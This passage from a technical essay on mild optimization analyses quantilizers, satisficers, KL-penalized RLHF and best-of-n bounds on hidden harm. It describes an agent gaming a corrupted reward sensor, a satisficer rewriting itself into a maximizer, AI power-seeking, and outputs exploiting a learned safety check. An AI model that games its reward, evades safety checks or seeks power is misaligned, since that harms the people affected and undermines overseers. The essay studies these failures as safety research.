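| 0.00005 | certain | certain | 1,000 | 1 in 50 |

The probability of success stops rising at q = 0.05, but the expected value can still grow 500-fold. The proof that limits expected harm also limits expected value to 1/q times the human average, as long as no action has negative value. Even a small multiple can add a lot of value when the human average is high. For example, a research programme that finds a cure once in 1,000 attempts could find one in every 100 with q = 0.1, while expected harm would be at most 10 times the human level.

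### Actual harm may not rise

The k/q limit describes the worst case. When q = p and the proxy only separates success from failure, a quantilizer that breaks ties in proportion to the base distribution simply draws from the human attempts that succeed. Its probability of catastrophe is the share of successful human attempts that are catastrophic. This share reaches k/p only if every catastrophe happens during a successful attempt:

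| Where the catastrophes happen | Task achieved 1 time in 20 | Task achieved once in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Only in failed attempts | 0 | 0 |
| Equally often in successes and failures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| In successful attempts as far as possible | 1 in 50,000 | certain |

If success and catastrophe are unrelated, the system always achieves something that people almost never manage and is no more dangerous than they are, even though the guarantee is empty. An empty guarantee is therefore no evidence of danger, but it does leave the designer needing some other reason to be confident that the system is safe.

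How success relates to harm depends on the task. In Carey's Hopper experiment, selecting for the proxy also selected for good behaviour. At Domino's, speeding saved time but made crashes more likely. The relation may be worse for very rare successes, because a harmful shortcut can be more common than a real success. In MIRI's example, a system could cut cancer rates by giving people another fatal illness. Suppose that people would find a real cure once in a billion attempts and choose the fatal plan once in 100 million, and that the proxy counts both as successes. The fatal plan would then make up 10 of every 11 successes, and a quantilizer selective enough to succeed every time would choose it with a probability of 91%. If people chose the fatal plan only once in 10 billion attempts, the probability would be 9%. A developer could hardly tell these two cases apart by watching people, because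 people would almost never find the cure or choose the fatal plan.

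## Satisficers: what an acceptance threshold guarantees

Two different designs share the name "satisficer". Both accept only actions whose proxy score reaches a threshold t. An *unrestricted satisficer* may take any acceptable action, and the harm it can do has no useful limit. A *sampling satisficer* draws its action at random from the acceptable part of the base distribution, which makes it a kind of quantilizer.

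### Taking any acceptable action

Someone who takes the first flat that is good enough is satisficing, whatever order they view the flats in. Similarly, if the delivery system needs a proxy score of 8, it can reach it by carrying one order, speeding or running red lights. A satisficer that checks the gentlest option first will carry one order, while one that checks the riskiest first will run red lights.

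The worst case is therefore the worst acceptable action. That action can be more harmful than a maximizer's choice, because the most harmful action may score slightly below the maximum. If people would take some acceptable action once in 10 million decisions, it could do 10 million times the average harm k, and the average could still be k.

### Why a satisficer might build a maximizer

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer may build a maximizer or turn into one. If a satisficer has a plan that reaches its target, a maximizer with the same objective could carry out that plan too, and would abandon it only for something with a higher expected score. Creating the maximizer therefore also reaches the target. For a system that can rewrite itself, this may be easier than working out the original plan. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because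 a competent maximizer reaches any threshold that some other plan reaches, provided that building it takes few resources.

This shows only that a satisficer could accept becoming a maximizer, not that it would prefer to. Readers of Armstrong's post objected that a satisficer already on course to reach its target has no reason to change, but one of them found a case where it does. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or hold out for 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so she expects 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10 and expect 9, so she rewrites herself as one. Another reader replied that an agent able to commit to a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9. That agent wouldn't need to rewrite itself, but in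 this game it would behave just as a maximizer would.

According to MIRI, Taylor replied that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer with a fixed q has no target score to reach, and its density ratio is still capped.

### Drawing from the base distribution

A satisficer can draw actions from the base distribution γ until one reaches the threshold. Let q be the total base probability of the acceptable actions. This satisficer takes each acceptable action a with probability γ(a)/q, so it is a quantilizer with that q. Its expected hidden cost is therefore at most k/q, by the same proof as before.

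The designer of a quantilizer chooses q, and the threshold follows. The designer of a sampling satisficer chooses the threshold, and q depends on how often trusted people reach it. A more ambitious threshold therefore weakens the guarantee, sometimes dramatically. Suppose a firm's drivers save 4 minutes per trip on average, with a normal (bell-curve) distribution and a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and cause a serious crash once in 100,000 trips:

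| Minutes a trip must save | Share of human trips that qualify (q) | Probability of a serious crash, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 6 | 16% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 1 in 2,300 |
| 10 | 0.13% | 1 in 135 |
| 12 | 0.003% | 1 in 3 |
| 14 | 0.00003% | no limit |

The first 2 extra minutes weaken the guarantee about 3-fold, but going from 10 to 12 weakens it more than 40-fold.

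The guarantee can also weaken even if nobody changes the settings. If heavy traffic adds 2 minutes to every trip, a threshold of 8 becomes as hard to meet as a threshold of 10 was before, and the limit on crashes rises from 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 135. A quantilizer would keep its q and accept slower trips.

Sally's game is an extreme case. If becoming a maximizer is the only strategy that reaches her target, a sampling satisficer will choose it every time, no matter how rarely people would choose it. Taylor's reply therefore holds for a quantilizer with a fixed q, but not for a sampling satisficer with a fixed target.

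One remedy is to limit the number of draws. If the system gives up after 1,000 draws and keeps the driver at home, no trip can become more than 1,000 times as likely as it was among people. Even at a threshold of 12 minutes, the probability of a crash is then at most 1 in 100, but the system finds an acceptable trip only about 3% of the time.

Developers can also add a threshold without noticing. Suppose they rerun a 0.01-quantilizer until it produces a plan that interests them, and only 1 in 50 does. The density ratio of the plan they use can then be as high as 5,000 instead of 100.

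### When some rewards are wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a result for an agent of this kind. The agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1, and observes that reward correctly except in a few corrupt states. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum observed reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its reward sensor.

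The agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- At most a known fraction ε of the states are corrupt.
- The agent can reach any state and stay there.
- High true rewards are common: for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At least half the states are therefore worth 0.5 or more.

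At least a fraction 1 − δ of the states should then be acceptable, and in the worst case all the corrupt ones are among them and are really worth nothing. The agent picks a corrupt state with a probability of at most ε/(1 − δ), and otherwise gets at least δ. Its long-run regret per step, meaning how far it falls short of an agent that knew the true rewards, is at most

1 − δ(1 − ε/(1 − δ)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √ε, which limits the regret to 1 − (1 − √ε)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most 0.06. At a threshold of 0.5, the limit is 0.50 because the agent may settle for mediocre states. At 0.999, it is 1 because every acceptable state may be corrupt. With the best threshold, the limit is 0.02 if 0.01% of the states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are and 0.53 if 10% are.

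This is essentially the k/q bound with a uniform base distribution over states. The loss from a corrupt state is at most 1, so k is at most ε, and q is at least 1 − δ. The theorem also guarantees good performance, because it assumes that good states are common. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have a regret close to 1. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can too, because it may still settle on a single corrupt state.

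In many real tasks an agent can't earn reward by staying in one place, so Everitt and colleagues also define a more general agent, which chooses among policies that collect their rewards from different states. Choosing at random among all high-reward policies would be unsafe, since thousands of them might get their reward from the same corrupt state. The general agent also has a regret bound, but it is often much weaker, and the algorithm needs too much data and computation to be practical.

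The paper's experiments used a small grid with one corrupt tile, which seemed to be worth 1 and was really worth 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method, and its softmax version chooses more randomly. The average true reward per step, over 100 runs of a million steps each, was:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
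|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile. The threshold agents did better in every case, but their results varied widely between runs, as expected when each agent makes a single random choice and keeps to it.

These results illustrate the idea more than they test the theorem, because high-reward tiles were rare and the third assumption failed. All three thresholds accept the same tiles, so an exact version of the agent would earn about 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four, whatever the threshold. The results for two and four tiles roughly agree with these figures. The results for one tile fall well short, especially at the threshold of 0.8, so the agents in the experiment probably didn't match the one in the theorem.

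### Which base distribution makes it safe

Choosing at random doesn't guarantee safety. In another of the paper's examples, one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. With 100 actions, an agent that picks uniformly among the actions ends up in the corrupt state 99% of the time, while an agent that picks uniformly between the two states ends up there half the time.

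Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that a uniform distribution over outcomes can go badly wrong. They use "seeking power" to mean moving to positions that keep many options open, for example by staying alive. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, going left leads to death by a ghost, and going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and a satisficer picks at random from those worth at least 3. In two of the six possible orders, death is worth 0 and the satisficer always survives. In the other four, it survives half the time, so death is never more likely than survival.

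The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes with a larger set that contains n copies of it. Any utility function can be reshuffled by changing which outcome gets which utility. At least n times as many reshufflings make the larger set likelier than the smaller one as do the reverse. The theorem covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. This includes maximizers, satisficers that choose uniformly, best-of-n sampling from a uniform distribution, quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, and even a rule that picks the worst option.

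This is consistent with the quantilizer bound. Suppose 999 of 1,000 possible outcomes require the AI to seize power. If seizing power counts as a hidden cost of 1, a uniform base distribution has k = 0.999, so the bound k/q is useless even with no optimization (q = 1). If the base distribution instead comes from people who seize power once in 10,000 decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 100. The protection comes from the base distribution's information about what people would actually do, not from settling for less than the maximum.

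The theorem's relevance to real AI systems is less clear, partly because it counts every reshuffling of a utility function equally, whereas developers choose objectives deliberately. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems fail to establish the kind of power-seeking that arguments for existential risk depend on. But the theorem still shows that a threshold alone doesn't remove the tendency.

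### Newer designs with thresholds

Some later designs have proven guarantees, though mostly about reaching the target. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown chances of reward. The agent scores each action by n(E − R), where n is the number of times it has tried the action, E is the action's average reward so far and R is the target. Repeating an action that beats the target raises its score, and repeating one that falls short lowers it. If some action beats the target, the agent eventually chooses only actions that do. The proof concerns observed reward, so the agent may still settle on an action that does serious harm that the reward doesn't reflect.

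*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that lets a designer set targets for several quantities at once, with upper as well as lower limits. For example, a shopping agent might have to buy exactly 10 apples or oranges for at most 1 euro each. The algorithm guarantees that the expected totals meet the targets, if that is possible and the agent's model of the world is correct. A designer can also use it to cap the probability of a specific bad event, but only if the model includes that event.

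An upper limit rules out some maximizers, since a machine that buys as much fruit as possible would overshoot the target. However, an expected total of 10 could come from a 1% chance of 1,000, so Dima and colleagues suggest favouring plans with less variation. They also suggest staying close to a default policy learned from people and avoiding states from which the agent could cause great disorder. These measures are heuristics, and the guarantee doesn't limit hidden harms.

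The threshold can also be put on safety instead of performance. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) does this for language models that reason step by step, using a second model to score the safety of their reasoning. The share of safe responses rose sharply as scores approached the threshold, then levelled off at about 90%, so raising the threshold further would do little about the remaining 10%. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) calls it "safety hacking" when an output passes a learned safety test but is unsafe. This can happen because the safety score is also a proxy, and selection can exploit its errors.

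In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) prove guarantees for both safety and capability. Actual rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible for an action to bring a huge loss. Once it is used to high rewards, it avoids novel schemes that might lead to such a loss. If its predicted value falls below a fixed threshold, a trusted mentor takes over.

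Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average shortfall against its best mentor shrinks towards zero, while the agent asks mentors less and less often to guide its exploration. They also prove that the agent, when acting on its own, never triggers any sufficiently simple event that a computer program can detect until a mentor has triggered it. The capability theorem guarantees performance close to the best mentor's, not better, and the safety theorem does not rule out the agent repeating a disaster that a mentor has already caused.

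## How much reward a given distance from the base policy can buy

Developers of language models often train a model to earn a high reward while penalizing it for moving away from the model they started with; they seldom use quantilizers or fixed thresholds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes, they start with a base model trained on large amounts of text, fit a reward function to people's judgments of its answers, and then train the model to increase the reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the base model.

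The reward is the proxy score, and the base distribution is the base model's distribution over answers to a given prompt. The theorems take the base model as given, although it may be less trustworthy than the people whose text it learned from. The penalty on divergence from the base model is meant to keep the trained model where the reward function is accurate. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a second reason for the penalty: a small divergence suggests the model has kept most of its abilities.

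### Reward minus a penalty

With natural logarithms, the KL divergence of a new system π from the base distribution γ is

KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/γ(a)).

Training aims to maximize Σ π(a)U(a) − λ KL(π‖γ), where U(a) is the reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. The best possible system is

π_λ(a) = γ(a)e^(U(a)/λ)/Z,

where Z = Σ γ(a)e^(U(a)/λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra λ of reward makes an action about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

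An identity in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows why this is the best system. For any π,

Σ π(a)U(a) − λ KL(π‖γ) = λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π_λ).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if π equals π_λ. A developer can also maximize reward while keeping KL(π‖γ) at or below a limit K. The solution has the same form, with λ chosen so that KL(π_λ‖γ) equals K.

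### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n needs no further training of the model. The probability that an action a is among the n drafts is at most nγ(a), so the density ratio is at most n. As with the 16 drafted plans, the expected hidden cost is then at most nk, however the system chooses among the drafts. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study a softened version that favours high-reward drafts without always taking the top one. They find that softening helps when the reward function is poor.

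If rewards never tie and every answer is very unlikely, the rank of a random answer is a number u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n answers then has rank u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that density is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper limit on the KL divergence of best-of-n. Many papers had used it as the exact value, and so overstated how far best-of-n moves from the base model. If a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula was also much too high at n = 20 for the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which leaves a model few plausible answers.

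In the delivery example, three designs with about the same KL divergence compare as follows:

| | Base distribution | Quantilizer, q = 0.247 | Best-of-7 | KL penalty, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run red lights | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Speed | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Carry only one order | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Take back streets | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Take the main road | 0.50 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
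| **Expected proxy score** | **4.22** | **7.92** | **8.09** | **8.38** |
| **KL divergence** | **0** | **1.05** | **1.01** | **1.05** |
| **Largest density ratio** | **1** | **4.1** | **6.8** | **17.4** |

The KL penalty gets the highest score possible for its KL divergence. But its largest density ratio is 17.4, more than four times the quantilizer's, so if the drivers' average hidden harm is 0.2, its expected harm could be as high as 3.5, compared with 0.8 for the quantilizer. A quantilizer that was also allowed a ratio of 17.4 would score 10.1, the highest score possible for that ratio.

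Best-of-n comes close to the best system with the same KL divergence from the base policy. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove this for long texts in which each token (a word or part of a word) depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and the reward adds up along the text. As the text gets longer, the divergence per token between best-of-n and the KL-penalized solution shrinks to zero. The total divergence between them could still grow, and n has to rise exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 drafts. For a single choice, they show that the two match exactly only if the reward's distribution has a fixed maximum and an exponential tail below it.

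### A limit that no algorithm can beat

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves a limit on the gain in expected reward. It assumes that the reward is *sub-Gaussian* under the base model, which roughly means that its extreme values are at least as rare as those of a normal distribution. More exactly, for some σ and every number t, log E[e^(t(U − Ū))] is at most σ²t²/2, where Ū is the average reward and E is an average under the base model. Then any system with a KL divergence of K gains at most

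√(2σ²K).

The limit follows from the identity for the KL penalty. Because the identity's last term can't be positive, the expected reward of any system is at most λK + λ log Z for any λ > 0. The sub-Gaussian assumption implies that λ log Z is at most Ū + σ²/(2λ), so the gain is at most λK + σ²/(2λ). Setting λ to σ/√(2K) minimizes this bound and gives the limit, σ√(2K).

The limit applies to every system at that distance, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it. If the reward has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the KL-penalized solution reaches the limit exactly. Doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. The first nat allows a gain of up to 1.41 standard deviations, but going from 9 nats to 10 raises the limit by only 0.23.

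For best-of-n with normally distributed rewards, the figures are:

| n | KL divergence | Largest possible gain at that divergence | Gain from best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67σ | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 4.05σ | 3.85σ |

Going from 10 drafts to 10,000 multiplies the gain by 2.5 and the guaranteed upper limit on harm by 1,000. This is a poor trade-off if harm is a serious possibility, though the actual harm may rise much less.

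The limit depends on the base model as well as on the distance. Mroueh shows that if high rewards are somewhat more common under the base model than under a normal distribution, the limit gains an extra term proportional to K. A developer can raise the limit by starting from a model that occasionally gives outstanding answers. The limit can also be lower than √(2σ²K) if the new system's rewards cluster tightly around their average.

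### The exact gain, and how to predict it

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the upper limit with an equation. The best system for a penalty weight λ gains exactly

λ × [KL(π_λ‖γ) + KL(γ‖π_λ)].

The sum in brackets is the *Jeffreys divergence*, which measures the distance in both directions. To prove the equation, take the logarithm of the solution and rearrange it:

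U(a) = λ log(π_λ(a)/γ(a)) + λ log Z.

Averaging this under π_λ gives λ KL(π_λ‖γ) + λ log Z, and averaging it under γ gives −λ KL(γ‖π_λ) + λ log Z. The gain is the first average minus the second, which is λ times the sum of the two divergences. In the delivery example with λ = 2, the divergences are 1.05 and 1.03, so the expected score rises by 4.16, from 4.22 to 8.38.

This result needs no assumption about the tails of the reward. The paper presents it as disproving the square-root rule and calls the older limit unachievable. This goes too far, because when rewards are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and the equation reduces to √(2σ²K).

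Developers can estimate the gain from the base model alone, before training a new system. They sample answers to a prompt, score each answer's reward U and weight it in proportion to e^(U/λ). The estimated gain is the weighted average reward minus the plain average. Dividing the weighted average by λ and subtracting the logarithm of the plain average of e^(U/λ) gives the KL divergence. Repeating the calculation for different values of λ traces the curve of reward against KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that about 1,000 answers per prompt were usually enough, although small values of λ need more because a few high-reward answers then receive most of the weight.

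### Language models compared with the limit

Monteiro Paes and colleagues then measured how close real methods come to the curve. One task used BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and a model with 7 billion parameters had to answer them safely. The other used TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts that a model with 1 billion parameters had to summarize. PPO and GRPO are two reinforcement learning algorithms that train a model with a KL penalty. The researchers ran them 56 times with various settings, and they tried best-of-n with up to 10,000 drafts. The largest gains in reward were:

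| | BeaverTails | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |

Best-of-n stayed on or near the limit at every distance. The trained models reached about three quarters of the largest gain, except for PPO on TL;DR, which reached 55% in a noisy run and 48% in the run used for the main comparison.

The close match between best-of-n and the estimated limit at the far end of the curve is partly built into the method. The researchers estimated the limit by reweighting 10,000 answers per prompt, and no reweighting can do better than always choosing the best of them, as best-of-10,000 does. The estimate also can't show a divergence above log 10,000, or 9.21 nats, and the BeaverTails curve ends at 9.14. The true limit at that end may be higher, so the match at smaller distances is better evidence.

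The comparison also leaves out computation. Best-of-10,000 generates 10,000 answers for each one it uses, while PPO and GRPO require one round of training. Still, the shortfall of the trained models suggests that they had moved away from the base model in ways that weren't needed to earn their reward. By the identity for the KL penalty, a system's shortfall on the penalized objective is λ times its divergence from the best system. A developer therefore can't use the formula for π_λ to predict exactly what a model trained with PPO will do.

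### When the reward leaves something out

The gains described so far are in the proxy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compare a system trained on the proxy with one trained on the true value, using the same λ. Training on the proxy multiplies the odds of a harmful action against a harmless one by e^(c(a)/λ), where c(a) is again the hidden cost. For a given hidden cost, this factor grows exponentially in 1/λ, so the same error does more damage when the penalty is smaller.

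If running red lights causes all the hidden harm in the delivery example, each such trip costs 20. With λ = 2, a system trained on the true value would run red lights about once in 100,000 trips, while the one trained on the proxy does so on 17% of them. As the penalty weakens, the true value rises at first and then collapses:

| λ | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 4.22 | 4.02 |
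| 4 | 6.28 | 5.19 |
| 2 | 8.38 | 4.90 |
| 1 | 10.70 | −0.13 |

The researchers suggest that their result explains earlier experiments in which heavily optimizing a learned reward made answers worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* reports that controlling KL divergence is enough if the errors are independent of the true value and light-tailed, but not if they are heavy-tailed.

Averaging several reward models can reduce the loss from using a proxy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with n models, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, provided the models' errors average out to zero. If every model omits the same harm, averaging doesn't correct the omission, so it does little to prevent the kind of harm that mild optimization is supposed to limit.

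Good training data may not reveal the error either. Suppose people never compare an answer that used a web search with one from memory. A reward model could then add any fixed amount to the score of every answer that used a search and still fit all the comparisons perfectly.

### What a KL budget allows rare harm to do

To succeed every time at a task that people achieve 1 time in 20, a system needs a KL divergence of at least log 20, or 3.0 nats, from the human base policy. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 has exactly this divergence, and if a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy, its chance under the quantilizer is at most 1 in 50,000. Knowing only that the KL divergence is at most log 20 gives a much weaker guarantee.

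Let ε be the base probability of the catastrophe and x its probability under the new system. Sorting actions into catastrophic and harmless ones can't increase the divergence, so

x log(x/ε) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − ε)) ≤ K.

The left-hand side is at least x log(1/ε) − log 2, which means that

x ≤ (K + log 2)/log(1/ε).

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves nearly the same bound, with 0.74 in place of log 2 (about 0.69). With K = log 20 and ε = 0.000001, this bounds the probability of catastrophe at 27%. The exact maximum is 26%, which a system reaches by making the catastrophe that likely and scaling down the probability of everything else in proportion. That is about 13,000 times the maximum probability allowed by the quantilizer's guarantee.

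A limit on KL divergence allows a large increase in the probability of catastrophe because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio. Making the catastrophe a million times as likely adds only 13.8 to that logarithm. Raising its probability from one in a million to one in 1,000 can use as little as 0.006 nats of a limit of 3. To guarantee a probability of at most 1 in 50,000 through KL divergence alone, the developer would have to lower the limit to 0.00004 nats. The system could then succeed at most 5.2% of the time, compared with 5% for people.

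A KL budget also doesn't limit expected harm in general. Suppose a catastrophe has probability ε under the base policy and does harm k/ε, so the base policy's expected harm is always k. As ε shrinks, the highest probability of catastrophe that the budget permits falls slowly while the harm rises quickly, so the maximum expected harm grows without limit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about learning algorithms, where information measures based on KL can stay small while rare extreme events dominate.

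The budget permits this outcome, but a trained system won't necessarily produce it. If the proxy scores every success 1 and every failure 0, the KL-penalized solution raises the probability of every success by the same factor. Its density ratio never exceeds 20, and it behaves exactly like a quantilizer with the same success rate. The catastrophe becomes likely only if the proxy scores it far above an ordinary success, or if training strays from this solution. With λ = 0.34, the system succeeds half the time, and a catastrophic attempt would need a score of about 4.7 to take up a third of the probability. The developer may not know whether the proxy has a loophole that large.

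If the developer knows that rewards lie between −B and B, the density ratio of the KL-penalized solution is at most e^(2B/λ). This restores a quantilizer-style bound, but often a very loose one. With B = 1 and λ = 0.1, the bound is about 485 million.

### Stricter measures of distance

The *chi-squared divergence* is the average density ratio under the new system, minus 1. Because it averages the ratio instead of its logarithm, rare actions affect it much more. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that an event with base probability ε can rise in probability to at most √((1 + χ²)ε), where χ² is the divergence. A limit on the largest density ratio is stricter, because the event's probability can then rise only to that limit times ε.

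A quantilizer that draws from exactly the top 5% has a density ratio of 20 for everything it does. Its KL divergence is therefore log 20, its average density ratio is 20 and its largest is 20. Setting each limit at that level makes for a fair comparison of the probabilities they allow:

| Base probability of the event | KL divergence at most log 20 | Average density ratio at most 20 | Largest density ratio at most 20 |
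|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 53% | 1 in 7 | 1 in 50 |
| 1 in a million | 27% | 1 in 224 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 18% | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 13% | 1 in 224,000 | 1 in 50 billion |

If an event's frequency among people falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the KL limit only halves. The chi-squared limit falls by a factor of 1,000, and the limit from the largest ratio falls by a factor of a million.

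All three belong to one family, the Rényi divergences, which have an order α from 1 upwards. A lemma in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) implies that if the divergence of order α is D, the event's probability can rise from ε to at most (e^D × ε)^((α − 1)/α). Order 2 gives the chi-squared bound, and infinite order gives the bound from the largest ratio. As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes the KL divergence. But the exponent goes to zero and the bound becomes useless, as *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) points out, so the KL bound needs its own proof.

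A KL budget also allows a higher success rate than a quantilizer when success is rare. At a task that people achieve once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 succeeds at most 1 time in 50 million, while a KL budget of log 20 allows a success rate of up to 17%. Certain success would take a budget of log 1,000,000,000, or 20.7 nats. A one-in-a-million catastrophe can be made certain with only 13.8 nats, so a budget large enough for certain success again gives no protection when success is rarer than catastrophe.

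Best-of-n satisfies the strict limit by construction. Best-of-20 has a KL divergence of at most 2.05 nats. That bound alone would allow the one-in-a-million catastrophe to happen 18% of the time, but best-of-20 also caps the density ratio at 20, which keeps the probability at or below 1 in 50,000. A developer who reports only the KL divergence leaves out most of that guarantee. The cap can also be lost if the developer trains a new model to imitate the answers best-of-n chose, as Meta did for Llama 2, because the new model may give answers that best-of-n almost never would.

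For systems that need training, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes adding a chi-squared penalty, and Zhang and colleagues propose limiting Rényi divergence for heavy-tailed rewards.

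## Many decisions in a row

A cap on the density ratio of each decision can allow an enormous increase in harm over a long series of decisions. Suppose a scheduling system at the delivery firm decides every evening whether to give a driver an overtime shift. Human schedulers make this decision by tossing a coin. The system's proxy counts deliveries, so it ranks overtime above no overtime. One overtime shift does no harm, but a driver who works ten in a row falls asleep at the wheel.

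Human schedulers have a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing overtime on all of a given ten evenings. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that decides each evening separately always chooses overtime, so the driver is certain to fall asleep, even though no single decision has a density ratio above 2.

### How the ratio multiplies

The probability of a course of action is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its density ratio is the product of the steps' ratios. If each of those can be as high as 1/q, the ratio for T steps can reach (1/q)ᵀ:

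| Steps | q = 0.99 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.87 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 194 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | about 10⁴⁶ | about 10³⁰¹ |

If one in a million human courses of action is catastrophic, the guarantee at q = 0.5 no longer limits the probability of catastrophe after 20 steps. A quantilizer that discards only the worst 1% of options at each step can still make a particular course of 1,000 steps 23,000 times as likely as it would be for a human.

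### Choosing a whole plan at once

The designer can instead quantilize once over complete plans, here ten-evening schedules ranked by total deliveries. The density ratio of a plan is then at most 1/q, however many steps it has. At q = 0.5, the chance of ten overtime shifts in a row is 1 in 512. The average schedule has 6.2 overtime shifts, compared with 5 for people and 10 for the system that decides each evening separately.

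If the world responds between decisions, the system has to choose a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation. Carey analyses multi-step games by treating a whole policy as one action. Keeping the top 1% of the demonstrations then applies 6.6 bits of selection to the entire game, no matter how many moves it lasts.

The drawback is that those few bits have to cover the whole task. With q = 1/1,024, a system has 10 bits in total, or an average of 0.01 bits per step in a 1,000-step task. Spreading them evenly is equivalent to discarding the worst 0.7% of options at each step.

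Suppose each of the 1,000 steps offers a good option and a bad one, and people choose between them at random. They make 500 good choices on average, and a quantilizer with 10 bits makes about 553. Quantilizing each step at q = 0.5 would get all 1,000 right, but it takes 1,000 bits. If only ten steps matter, 10 bits are enough to get them all right.

Some tasks fail if any step goes wrong. If human errors are independent, a task of 1,000 steps looks like this:

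| Human success rate per step | Human success rate for the whole task | Success rate with 10 bits, at most | Bits needed for certain success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 37% | certain | 1.4 |
| 99% | 1 in 23,000 | 4.4% | 14.5 |
| 90% | about 1 in 10⁴⁶ | less than 1 in 10⁴² | 152 |

Whole-plan quantilization therefore works well for long tasks that people often complete, but is nearly useless for tasks that people almost always ruin with a mistake at some step. People who can notice and fix their mistakes will do better than these figures, so making errors reversible may help more than a few extra bits of optimization.

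### When separate decisions are safe

MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Taylor analyzes two rounds of a game in which a player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as the score. The base distribution is uniform and q is 1/8. If the system quantilizes each round separately, both numbers are at least 0.875 and the average total is 1.875. If it quantilizes the pair, it picks from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and the average total is 1.67.

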